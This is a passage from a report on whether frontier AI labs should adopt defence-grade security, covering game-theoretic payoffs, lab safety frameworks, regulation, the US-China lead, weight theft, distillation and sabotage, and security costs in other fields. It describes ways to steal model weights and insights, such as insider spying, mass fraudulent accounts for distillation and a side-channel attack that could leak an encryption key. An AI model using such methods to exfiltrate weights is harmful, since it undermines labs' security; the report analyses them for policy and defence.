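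The loss per percentage point is $300 million, which includes the business a lab could have taken from its hardened rival by staying lax. In this example, $4.5 billion divided by $300 million gives a switch at 15%. The same method gives the other boundaries:

| Slowdown | What each lab prefers | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | To harden, whatever the other does | No conflict |
| 5–15% | To harden if the other does | Coordination problem |
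| 15–45% | To stay lax, though both would gain if both hardened | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 45% | To stay lax, even if the other would harden | Both are better off lax |

A slowdown of a fifth to a third, the rough guess for human researchers, would put labs in a prisoner's dilemma. But this depends on dollar figures that nobody has measured. If the benefits of hardening were twice as large, the prisoner's dilemma would begin at a 30% slowdown, and a 20% slowdown would be a coordination problem. A lab at SL5 would also compete against companies that already accept some slowdown of their own. OpenAI, for example, now trains its frontier models in offline environments.

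Even a coordination problem can be hard to solve. With a 10% slowdown, A gains from hardening on average only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that B will harden too. That confidence is harder to reach with more labs. If A has four rivals and each is independently 80% likely to harden, the chance that all four do is only 41%. That is below the 50% threshold, so A does better on average by staying lax if a single lax rival is enough to cause the losses in the table.

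Real labs make these decisions repeatedly, so a lab can harden for as long as its rival does and relax if the rival stops. Cheating therefore brings only a short-term gain. But a rival could claim to be hardened when it isn't. Amodei wants every frontier lab to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has promised to do this without waiting for its rivals. If such evaluators also checked security, a lab would have more reason to trust that its rivals had hardened too.

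### What the labs' own rules say about competitors

Frontier labs publish safety frameworks that describe the protections they plan to apply as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all addressed the possibility that rivals will do less.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, covers this question in the most detail. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments include keeping its existing protections against model theft and paying for ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. The industry-wide recommendations include security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could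 automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to follow those recommendations unilaterally, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

This was a retreat from earlier versions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of the industry-wide recommendations used to be Anthropic's unilateral commitments. An appendix now restores part of them under certain conditions. Two of its three cases apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

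| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay development and release as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
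| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The commitments to delay don't cover the hardest case in the two-lab example, in which a close rival stays lax. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in situations that the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to pause. A single unsafe competitor is also enough to keep the second commitment from taking effect. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, its board and an independent trust that oversees the company must approve the decision.

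OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as published in April 2025, allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer. This last condition limits a race to the bottom, but the weaker the other developer's safeguards are, the further OpenAI could lower its own.

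OpenAI applied the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with a critical level of hacking ability. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had already begun to rewrite the framework, so the clause on competitors could change.

Google DeepMind treats strong security as something the industry should adopt together. When it published version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025, it described its recommended security levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply" (Google DeepMind, 2025). That version says Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Nevo criticized it for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

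Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, added a stricter standard called Security Level 2+. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the addition but found that the framework still relies on the company's judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. So a rival deciding whether to harden would have little independent evidence of what Google was doing.

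These clauses show that the labs see the competitive problem, but not how large the handicap is, because a company has an interest in keeping its options open even if hardening handicapped it only slightly. None of the three has publicly promised SL5, alone or together with the others.

### How common rules would change the payoffs

A rule that applied to all domestic labs could remove the reward for staying lax. In the two-lab example with a 20% slowdown, a lab with a hardened rival earns $1.5 billion a year more by staying lax than by hardening. Hardening becomes the better choice if the expected annual penalty for staying lax exceeds that amount, so if inspectors catch half of all violators each year, the fine has to exceed $3 billion.

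If the lab expects its rival to ignore the rule, hardening costs it $4.5 billion, and the fine would have to exceed $9 billion. A rule that labs expect everyone to follow can therefore work with much smaller penalties. With a 10% slowdown, reliable information about the rival could be enough without any fine.

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to set such rules. They expect standards that Congress makes mandatory for all developers of high-risk models to achieve the best compliance but also to burden industry most. Making security a condition of federal contracts covers only companies that want those contracts. Certification by an industry group gives labs less incentive to comply, and voluntary cooperation with government leaves each lab free to choose its own practices. Certification and voluntary cooperation could be enough if labs mainly need to know that others will harden too,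 but they are unlikely to work in a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab gains by not hardening whatever the others do.

One utility's poor security can endanger the whole electric grid, so an industry group set voluntary standards. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and the group asked Congress for the power to enforce them, which it received in 2005. But legal authority doesn't guarantee enforcement. Between 2010 and 2023, the US office that enforces privacy rules for health records lost 30% of its investigators, while complaints and data breaches rose substantially. If enforcement weakened like this in AI, labs that followed the rules would again be at a disadvantage.

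OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want common requirements. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems, and Amodei wants labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards. Such requirements are easy to support before anyone writes a specific rule, and these statements don't mean that either company would support SL5. Amodei also says that some kinds of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government help.

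Common rules might reduce the security each lab needs. Anthropic argues that developers under a credible safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Labs could then share some facilities or security staff, though they would still have to defend against foreign states.

### What common rules could not equalize

The same rule can take a far larger share of one lab's revenue than another's. If 300 security specialists are assumed to cost $300 million a year, that is about 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but 30% of the revenue of a lab that brings in $1 billion a year. A smaller lab needs fewer guards and shielded rooms, but it still has to design a secure network, review its code and test its defenses against the same attackers.

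Suppose, in the two-lab example, that $500 million of a large lab's yearly security expenses are fixed. If two labs a fifth that size compete instead, each gets a fifth of the benefits of hardening and a fifth of the losses from slower research, but still pays the full $500 million. The small labs then face a prisoner's dilemma once hardening slows research by about 8%, compared with 15% for the large labs. If a rule makes every lab harden and research slows by 20%, a large lab gains $2.5 billion a year and a small one gains $0.1 billion, a fifth as much relative to its size. If research slows by more than 25%, the small lab is worse off than if no lab had hardened.

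Mitch and colleagues warn that strict standards could keep smaller companies out of the market for this reason. Their main remedy is to scale requirements to a company's risk and its ability to carry them out. Anthropic's policy likewise says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. But a small lab can have a very dangerous model, and exempting the lab because of its size would make it an easier target for thieves and a faster competitor to the labs that have to comply. Basing exemptions on what a lab's models can do would avoid much of this problem, but would give no relief to a small lab at the frontier.

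Public money could help such a lab more than an exemption. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially, and the government-owned facilities Nevo describes would be one example. Small labs could rent secure capacity there and avoid much of the fixed cost of building their own. But one successful attack on a shared site could expose several labs at once, and the labs would have to trust the operator to keep their secrets from one another.

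Even labs of equal size would be affected differently. A lab with many foreign researchers would lose more from strict vetting, and one that spreads its largest training runs across several sites would lose more from the draft standard's single-site rule. A company with other large businesses can also wait longer for a delayed model to earn money than one that depends on selling access to its latest model.

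## Does hardening shrink or protect a lead over foreign rivals?

US rules could impose the same burden on every American lab, but they would not bind Chinese labs. Some people conclude that strict security would slow the United States down while less restricted rivals caught up. Others reply that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. Situational Awareness, an essay series about the approach of superintelligence, argues that China has a clear path to being competitive unless US labs drastically improve their security. It also argues that every month of lead matters for safety, which is a reason to worry about slowing down too. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but that developers still need to go slower.

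### A break-even rule

The disagreement is partly about quantities, so it helps to put both effects in months. Hardening preserves the lead when

slowdown × period < fall in theft probability × (lead − lead left after a theft)

The left side is the progress a country loses by hardening, and the right side is the lead it keeps on average because theft is less likely. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, a theft would leave it one month ahead, and a year of hardening lowers the chance of theft by 50 percentage points. Hardening then saves an average of 2.5 months of lead. If it slows research by 10%, the country loses 1.2 months of progress over the year, so hardening is worth doing. If it slows research by 25%, the country loses three months, which is more than hardening saves.

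The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the 10% example, where hardening gains 1.3 months. The ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Net effect on the lead, in months | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 10% | 5% to 40% | +1.9 to −2.3 | 21% |
| Fall in theft probability | 50 points | 10 to 80 points | −0.7 to +2.8 | 24 points |
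| Lead | 6 months | 3 to 9 months | −0.2 to +2.8 | 3.4 months |
| Period | 12 months | 6 to 24 months | +1.9 to +0.1 | 25 months |
| Lead left after a theft | 1 month | 0 to 3 months | +1.8 to +0.3 | 3.6 months |

The result depends most on how much hardening slows research. The rough guess for human researchers is a slowdown of a fifth to a third, a range that includes the break-even value. A 20% slowdown delays the lab by 2.4 months, and hardening still barely protects its lead, but a 33% slowdown delays it by four months and clearly shrinks the lead. The result depends almost as much on how far hardening lowers the probability of theft, for which there is even less evidence.

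If the slowdown is large, its duration matters more than it appears from the table. A lab slowed by 20% for two years loses 4.8 months, while preventing a single theft saves at most the five months the theft would erase. Long hardening therefore helps a lab's lead only if the slowdown is small or thieves would otherwise strike repeatedly. This favors preparing early and switching on the most restrictive measures late, as the SL5 Task Force envisions.

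The average lead can also be the wrong measure. Suppose the government wants at least three months to test a dangerous model before China has one like it, and hardening cuts the chance of theft from 60% to 10%. Without hardening, the United States has a 40% chance of keeping a lead that long. With hardening and a 25% slowdown, its lead shrinks from six months to three, but its chance of keeping those three months is 90%. A country that needs a minimum lead might therefore accept a slowdown that fails the break-even rule.

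If Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, for example, came entirely off the US lead, the lead would shrink by 1.4 months, and the better security would have to lower the chance of theft by 28 percentage points to make up for it. If the delay set back progress by only three days (the upper end of the projection Lifland reports), a reduction of two percentage points would be enough.

### How far ahead are US models?

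Six months is a reasonable middle estimate of the lead, but recent figures range from about two months to a year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a proprietary model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the lag was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier. With this method, the lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model is released, so the result depends heavily on the measurement date.

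Estimates of the gap also depend on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing a model with the nearest stronger or weaker one on the frontier will under- or overestimate the gap. Fitting a trend line to each country's models avoids this, but it can hide a sudden change in pace.

Developers and outside testers also disagree about how far the same model trails the frontier. DeepSeek wrote that its V4 was three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that V4 Pro performed at the level of GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier, The Decoder reported. CAISI also thought the gap was widening.

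Harder tests tend to make the gap look larger. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur's article on why US models have pulled ahead again, describes how a widely used index added real software projects, research tasks and more private questions in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the old version to 12th on the new one, with 47 points to the leader's 65.

The gap in hacking ability may be the most relevant one for security. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, the institute judged that the gap had broadly held. A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American hacking assessment, while top US models averaged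 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

Some observers expect a bigger lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a lag of up to nine months. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

The tests cover only models that outsiders can use. US labs may have stronger unreleased models, which a thief would want most. The lead between unreleased models is therefore the right number to put in the rule when a country is deciding whether to harden, but nobody outside the labs can measure it.

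### How likely is a theft?

No theft of a US frontier model's weights is publicly known, and the known cases involve other assets. Thiergart described a Chinese engineer at Google who took more than 500 documents about chip design. That case shows that an insider can take secrets from a company with a good reputation for security. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder. The labs allegedly took only the model's answers, without breaking into systems that hold the weights.

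The lack of publicly known weight thefts is weak evidence of safety, because victims may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. In one poll that Dean used for the AI 2027 security forecast, ten participants gave a 47% chance that the US government would discover a theft of weights within a month.

In an earlier poll, 21 of 27 participants (78%) at a security workshop agreed that a state would most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030. The 78% is the share who thought theft likely, not an estimate of its probability. If the chance of theft were 75% over five years, with the same risk each year, the yearly risk would be about 24%. Even perfect security could then reduce the chance of theft by only 24 points in a year. This would save 1.2 months of lead, just enough to cancel a 10% slowdown. The 50-point fall in the example is therefore too generous for an average year,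 but more plausible for a year in which a capable state makes the theft a top priority.

Hardening a single lab may also do little to reduce the country's risk of theft. If two US labs have similar models and only one hardens, a thief can steal from the other. The hardened lab still protects its own work, but the national lead is safe only if every leading lab is hard to steal from.

In Dean's April 2025 forecast, China steals the most advanced US model in early 2027, and the leading US lab responds by moving to SL4. The table compares the forecast with events up to early December 2026.

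| Forecast | Events so far |
|---|---|
| The United States stays about six months ahead until the theft | Most estimates for released models fall between two and nine months |
| The leading US lab reaches SL3 for its weights by the end of 2026 | One outside estimate puts frontier labs broadly at SL3 |
| China starts merging its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026 | Moonshot was still releasing its own models in the autumn |
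| China steals the leading US weights in early 2027 | Not yet due, and no earlier theft of weights is publicly known |

The forecast has been fairly accurate about the size of the lead and about US security. It also included an early merger of Chinese labs, which was supposed to help China harden quickly, but no such merger is visible. Neither result helps much in predicting whether the theft will happen.

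### Catching up without the weights

A rival can still catch up without getting the weights. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. Securing the weights does almost nothing to limit any of the sources of the second part, which include smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return to China, and training on the outputs of US models.

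**Leaked insights** could save a rival years of work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible, even for amateurs. Dean assumes that by the end of 2026, 20 of the 2,000 people with broad access to the leading US lab's secrets will be passing them to China. That is a guess, loosely based on the share of spies in the Manhattan Project, but a secure enclave for model weights would not stop any such spies from describing what they know. A lab can reduce this leak through compartmentalization, which is one of the measures most likely to slow its research. Adding compartmentalization to the rule would therefore increase both the protection against rivals and the delay to the lab's own work.

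**Training on a model's outputs**, known as distillation, needs only a customer's access and takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Anthropic thinks it can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the frontier but not past it. The accounts in Anthropic's complaint averaged about 670 exchanges each, so none had to stand out for heavy use. A lab can look for groups of related accounts, but it can't keep a model's outputs secret while it sells access, so an isolated research network helps against distillation only before release.

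Open-weight releases give rivals a model for free. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3, and about three months behind China's Kimi, by Raschka's measure. A Chinese lab would therefore gain little from it at the moment. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models.

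Security cannot prevent rivals from discovering methods independently. 祁 credits much of China's earlier catching up to better algorithms, architectures and training efficiency, achieved with far fewer chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues instead that Chinese models show no advantage in efficiency and that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen. Either way, a rival will often discover or hear of a method without accessing the lab's files.

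These routes reduce the benefit of hardening, because a rival would have closed some of the gap anyway. If a rival used them to recover 40% of the lead that security protects, the saving in the example would fall from 2.5 months to 1.5, and the break-even slowdown from 21% to 12.5%.

They also reduce the cost. A lab that follows the leader by copying its outputs or methods will slow down when there is less to copy. The corrected cost is

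slowdown × period × (1 − share of the rival's progress that depends on the leader)

If half of the rival's progress depends on the leader, a 25% slowdown for a year shrinks the lead by 1.5 months instead of three. That is why tilmanr and Schaeffer want to know how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, not just how large it is now. Nobody has a good estimate of the share of Chinese progress that depends on US labs. It would probably fall over time if US labs cut off distillation, since Chinese labs would then have to rely on their own work.

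Closing these routes would also make theft more damaging, because the US lead would be longer. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the United States tightens its controls on chips and distillation and its lead grows to 12 to 24 months, according to The Decoder. With an 18-month lead and the other inputs unchanged, hardening would save 8.5 months, enough to justify a slowdown of up to 71%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so its scenario may be optimistic. But the arithmetic suggests that export controls and lab security work better together.

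### What a thief can do without enough chips

Stolen weights are useful only to someone who can run them. Feith (2026) testified to the US Senate that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Astral Codex Ten puts total US computing power at ten times China's. Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that limited access to chips and capital was holding Chinese labs back.

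A state with a tenth of the computing power could still run a stolen model for hacking or intelligence analysis, using only a small part of its capacity. But the number of copies matters for research. If two countries have the same model but one can run only a tenth as many automated researchers, that country's next model will probably arrive later or be weaker.

The lead would then grow back after a theft. Suppose the theft leaves the United States one month ahead and the thief's research afterwards runs at half the US speed. The lead grows by half a month every month, so after ten months it is back to six. The rule counts the five lost months in full, so it exaggerates the damage unless the lead is needed during those ten months because AI reaches a decisive level of ability.

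Stolen insights would partly make up for having fewer chips. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power a model needs every eight months, a rival with a tenth of US computing power that stole eight months of insights it didn't already have would, in effect, have a fifth. That is a large gain, but the rival could still run far fewer experiments than US labs.

The US advantage in chips also gives US labs some computing power to spare for security. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. The 13% longer training step that Asad and Grunseid measured with confidential computing would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 8.8-fold, which by the same conversion shortens the lead by 0.6 to 1.3 months. This loss occurs only once if the overhead stays the same, whereas slower research shortens the lead further every year. The spare computing power would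 shrink quickly if chips reached China more freely. Astral Codex Ten cites a calculation that allowing direct sales could cut the US advantage to about twofold.

The same essay argues that safety rules might even extend the US lead, partly because they push labs to secure their data centers against spies. But its cost estimate of 1% to 2% of training expenses is for testing and disclosure laws. Defense-grade security would cost far more, so the essay's conclusion doesn't apply to it without a separate estimate of how much it would slow labs down.

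### Sabotage

The break-even rule counts only theft, so it gives no reason to harden once a rival has caught up, even though sabotage would still be a threat. Thiergart warns that if two countries were level just as AI began to automate AI research, an attack that set one back by weeks could decide the race. Thiergart also warns that a hidden fault that slowly wasted a country's computing power might be very hard to detect.

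A simple way to account for sabotage is to add a second term to the saving, equal to the fall in the probability of an attack times the months of delay it would cause. A 10-percentage-point fall in the chance of a six-month setback saves 0.6 months on average, half the time lost in a year at a 10% slowdown. Dean expects Chinese sabotage to have a modest effect, slowing the leading US lab by 1% at the end of 2026 and 5% at the end of 2027. Dean forecasts a much larger slowdown from US sabotage of China, 40% by the end of 2027, on the assumption that US models will be far better at hacking.

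### Security at Chinese labs

Chinese labs would lose less ground to a hardened American lab if they had to harden too, but there is little public evidence of how secure they are. Dean offers numbers for the leading Chinese company, though they are a forecaster's judgment and not the result of inspections:

| Date | Weights: US | Weights: China | Insights: US | Insights: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
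| December 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The early levels are low because a company that plans to publish its weights has little reason to guard them, and one that is behind has few secrets that would help the leader. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November, so weight security mattered only briefly, if at all, for its best public model. A lab that works this way avoids most of the costs of an enclave. It may guard its unreleased models and training methods more closely, but outsiders can't easily tell.

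The later levels depend on China bringing its labs together in one isolated development zone because it fears American sabotage. Dean expects this to give China an advantage in 2027, since its staff and computers would be in one place while US data centers are spread out. Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to get US engineers to move to a remote site. In Dean's poll, which only ten people answered, participants also thought a foreign power was less likely to have a spy or coerced insider among 200 top researchers in a Chinese government project (32%) than in an American one (51%).

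Such a zone would slow Chinese research as well, because air gaps and strict compartments would create many of the same delays there. Losing chips to security would also hurt more in a country that has fewer of them. If both countries harden, the rule should use the difference between their slowdowns. With slowdowns of 25% in the United States and 10% in China, a year of hardening shortens the US lead by 1.8 months instead of three, and hardening passes the test again.

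Whether China would accept that slowdown probably depends on how close it is to the frontier. Dean expects Chinese labs to share information freely while they are well behind and to restrict it once they have something to lose. A successful theft could lead them to do so sooner. In Dean's forecast, China compartmentalizes its staff and watches them closely within months of stealing the American model.

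## Has high-assurance security become cheaper in other fields?

Whether hardening protects a lead depends mostly on how much it slows research, and that slowdown could shrink as labs get used to strict security. Other fields have had mixed results in reducing the burden of security. Encrypting web traffic once cut a server's output by more than two-thirds, and most websites now do it by default. But a Top Secret clearance still takes about eight months on average after years of reform.

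### Web encryption

TLS, formerly SSL, encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. In *Performance Analysis of TLS Web Servers* (2006), Coarfa, Druschel and Wallach reported that TLS cut the number of pages a server could deliver by a factor of 3.4 to 9. They simulated real traffic, including purchases at Amazon, and replaced the parts of TLS one at a time with dummy operations to measure how much each slowed the server. The biggest slowdown came from RSA, the public-key calculation that lets browser and server agree on a secret key when they connect. They expected faster processors to make the time spent on encryption small compared with a server's other work.

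Gmail began encrypting everything by default in January 2010. According to ImperialViolet's *Overclocking SSL* (2010), a blog post by the Google engineer Adam Langley, the change required no extra machines, and encryption took less than 1% of processor time on Gmail's front-end servers.

Faster processors can't be the whole explanation. A year later, *SSLShader*, by Jang, Han and colleagues, reported that one core of the latest processor could serve over 10,000 plain requests per second but set up at most 2,000 encrypted connections. That is a loss of at least 80%, about as bad as in the older measurements. The difference comes from how often a server has to do the RSA calculation. At these rates, a plain request takes 0.1 milliseconds and setting up encryption adds 0.4. Encryption therefore multiplies the work by five if every request needs a new connection, but adds only 8%, plus a little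 for encrypting the data itself, if 50 requests share one. An email service also does more work per request than a server that only delivers files, so encryption makes up an even smaller share of its work.

Better protocols reduced the overhead further. A browser that reconnects can resume its earlier session and skip RSA, and a change called False Start cut the network round trips needed for a new session from two to one. Google also cut the memory per connection from about 50 kilobytes to 5. Intel's newest processors had instructions for AES, a cipher that most large sites had avoided because an older one, RC4, ran faster. Engineers did this work once, and other websites could benefit by updating their software or buying a new server.

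### Memory-safe code

Programs written in C and C++ can read or write memory they should not access, and attackers exploit these errors to take over machines. The programming language Rust prevents most of these errors, largely because its compiler rejects code that could cause them.

Google has written much of Android's new low-level code in Rust. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of 70%. Surprisingly, developers also worked faster. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent 25% less time in review. Google undid medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

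The security figures are less precise than they look. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one known memory flaw, which Google fixed before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, while the historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000. The ratio is about 5,000 to one, which Vander Stoep gives as "more than 1000x", but a second known flaw would halve it. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws.

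The speed figures are stronger evidence because they cover far more changes and many of the same developers work in both languages. But they only measure time after a developer submits code for review, so they leave out time spent learning Rust or rewriting a program until the compiler accepts it. They also cover new code, so they are little help in estimating the work of rewriting an existing codebase.

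Even with these reservations, the Android data show that a security measure can reduce the total work by catching mistakes early. The cost models for secure software leave this out, because they add effort for every measure.

### Formally verified software

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a chain of machine-checked proofs that its code meets its specification, that the compiled program matches the code, and that the kernel enforces its access rules.

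The kernel took about 25 person-years, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. It has roughly 8,700 lines of code, which works out to about 350 lines per person-year. The group thinks it could repeat the work in under 10 person-years, or at least 870 lines per person-year, because much of the original effort went into new research, tools and proof libraries.

microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post by the seL4 co-developer Gernot Heiser, puts the cost at less than $400 per line without those one-off investments. The table applies this and two comparison figures to a kernel of seL4's size.

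| Approach | Cost per line | Cost of 8,700 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Similar university-built kernel without proofs | About $130–$200 | $1.2–$1.7 million |
| seL4 with proofs, excluding one-off tools | Under $400 | Under $3.5 million |
| Traditional certification to the second-highest level | About $1,000 | $8.7 million |

Verified code therefore cost two to three times as much as ordinary code from a comparable team, but less than half as much as traditional certification. The certification figure is an industry rule of thumb and the saving from a second attempt is the developers' own estimate, so neither is a measured fall in cost over time. The group has tried to reduce the cost further by generating code and proof together. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, a 2017 paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes this approach.

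The main obstacle for an AI lab is the size of its codebase, which Nevo writes can reach billions of lines at leading labs. At $400 per line, verifying 100,000 lines would cost $40 million, and verifying a billion would cost $400 billion. Unless AI makes proofs far cheaper, a lab could afford to verify the software that guards a weight enclave but not the research code inside it, which also changes too often to verify.

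### Defenses against processor flaws

A proof about software assumes that the processor behaves as documented. In early 2018, researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that broke this assumption. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast temporary memory. An attacker can work out secrets from those traces by timing memory responses.

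*Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) measured how much the defenses slowed programs on eight processors, some from before the attacks were discovered and some from after. For programs that constantly call the operating system, the slowdown fell from over 30% on older Intel chips to under 3% on the newest. On a test of JavaScript, the language that runs inside web pages, it stayed between 15% and 25%. Long calculations within a single program barely slowed down on any chip.

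The slowdown from these defenses shrank where manufacturers removed the flaw. To stop Meltdown, the operating system had to switch memory tables every time a program called it. Newer chips don't have the flaw, so the operating system can skip the switch. But every chip Behrens tested was still open to Spectre, so the browser had to add a check before every access to a list of data, and a page can make millions of these accesses. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) draws the same distinction between the Meltdown and Spectre families and warns that layers of defenses could slow many generations of hardware without making them safe.

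Behrens was cautiously optimistic because, for each attack discovered after 2018, either manufacturers had quickly fixed the flaw in new chips or software could stop the attack with negligible slowdown. Soon afterwards, researchers announced a new Spectre variant that also worked on chips with built-in protection. The recommended fix slowed one of Intel's newest processors by 26.7% in one test, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CPUs Suffer Performance Hit From New Spectre-v2 Mitigations*. Networking and storage slowed the most.

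Security fixes can slow a chip that is already in use. The hardware site Phoronix retested an Intel processor two years after its December 2023 launch and found it running at 93% of its original speed, as LinuxBot relayed in *The Surprising Spectre BHI Mitigation Performance Impact On Meteor Lake*. Fixes for the Spectre BHI variant were part of the reason. Fixes for a flaw found in 2025 slowed most affected Intel models by only 1% to 2%, but slowed one generation by 8.3%, according to Notebookcheck's *Spectre CPU vulnerability yet again discovered in 2018-2024 Intel CPUs*.

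Security overhead still seems to be falling overall for new chips. daily.dev's *Intel CPU security mitigation costs from Haswell through Panther Lake*, a summary of Phoronix tests from March 2026, reports much lower overhead on recent generations, although the newest generation still needs defenses against four Spectre-type attacks.

Those defenses aren't complete either. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* page reported an attack that read an AMD machine's protected memory at 5.47 bytes per second with every default defense of the relevant type switched on. At that speed, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take more than 11,000 years. But a thief who had found a 32-byte encryption key could copy it in about six seconds, and that key might unlock the weights.

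### Security clearances

Security clearance times have fluctuated. The average Top Secret investigation took 79 days in 2020, down from a peak of 411, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA Reports Improvements in Security Clearance Processing*. Investigations slowed again in fiscal 2024. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that investigation times have since fallen from 157 days to 60.

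But investigators only collect the facts. Another official then has to decide whether to trust the person, a stage called adjudication. In 2026, the whole process took 243 days on average for Top Secret, as ClearanceJobs reported:

| Clearance | Investigation | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | 59 days | 117 days |
| Top Secret | 97 days | 126 days |

The decision therefore takes longer than the investigation, especially for the lower clearance. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that decisions had slowed earlier in the fiscal year, even as the total time for a Top Secret clearance fell. But GAO found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose steadily from fiscal 2022 to 2025. GAO also doubted the schedule for the government's new vetting software, which is due in fiscal 2027.

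These numbers are hard to compare because the 60-day figure counts only the fastest 90% of cases, while the 97-day figure is an average of all of them. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* identifies five ways of timing the process and notes that one official figure changed from 104 days to 92 without explanation. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, GAO found in December 2025 that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, and that a third of the inaccurate data was off by more than 20%. A change of a few weeks therefore means little. But in late fiscal 2025, the process took 220 days for high-risk positions against a government goal of 75, a gap too large to be an error.

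Automation has removed some work and created more. Computers now check official records continuously, which has largely replaced the full reinvestigations that cleared staff used to go through every few years. When a check finds something suspicious, a person has to look into it. The backlog of these cases grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026. Together with a surge in new applications, it raised the total number of pending investigations from a low of 98,000 in January to over 152,000. In a steady queue,

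average wait = cases waiting ÷ cases completed per day

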